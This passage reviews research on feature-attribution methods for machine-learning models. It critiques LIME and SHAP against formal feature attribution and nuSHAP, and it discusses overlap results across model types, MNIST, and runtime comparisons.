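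LIME's values of around −0.8 are odd, because a method that merely failed to find the important pixels should score near 0. Many pixels probably never occur in any sufficient reason, so they tie with an FFA of 0. The way the comparison ordered these ties may have contributed to the negative values.

Yu and colleagues call the results of LIME and SHAP "quite erroneous", which assumes that FFA is the correct standard. One of their examples shows why this is debatable. A model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. FFA and LIME rank the feature "Asian" first, while SHAP gives it very little weight. The defendant is not Asian, which is presumably true of most people in the data. This fact may well be necessary to rule out exceptions, but it does little to distinguish the defendant from others, so a method that averages over typical inputs will give it a low score.

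In the paper's simplified income example, SHAP and LIME give some weight to the man's family relationship, which occurs in neither of the two sufficient reasons, and underrate his education, which occurs in both.

### Experiments with corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP on ten tabular data sets, with 50 instances from each, and on 20 MNIST images. To make the comparison fair, they recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and gave nuSHAP the same ones. They measured agreement on the top five features by rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top places. The table includes results for SHAP scores ranked with and without their signs.

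| Model | Data sets | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2 | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0.31 to 0.53 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 3 | 0.19 to 0.42 |
| Boosted trees | 3 | 0.05 to 0.43 |
| Convolutional neural network | 1 (MNIST) | 0.00 |

The paper concludes that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools. That fits the MNIST result but is too strong for the decision trees. The highest overlap, 0.84, comes from the iris data, which have only four features. Two random orders of four features would have an overlap of about 0.4, so 0.84 is well above chance, though less impressive than it looks.

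nuSHAP tests sufficiency on a sample of images, so its top five pixels for MNIST may partly reflect which images were in that sample. Its disagreement with SHAP therefore doesn't show which ranking is closer to how the network classifies digits.

nuSHAP was not slow. It took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per instance on the tabular data, where SHAP took up to 28 seconds, and 49 seconds on MNIST, where SHAP took 281.
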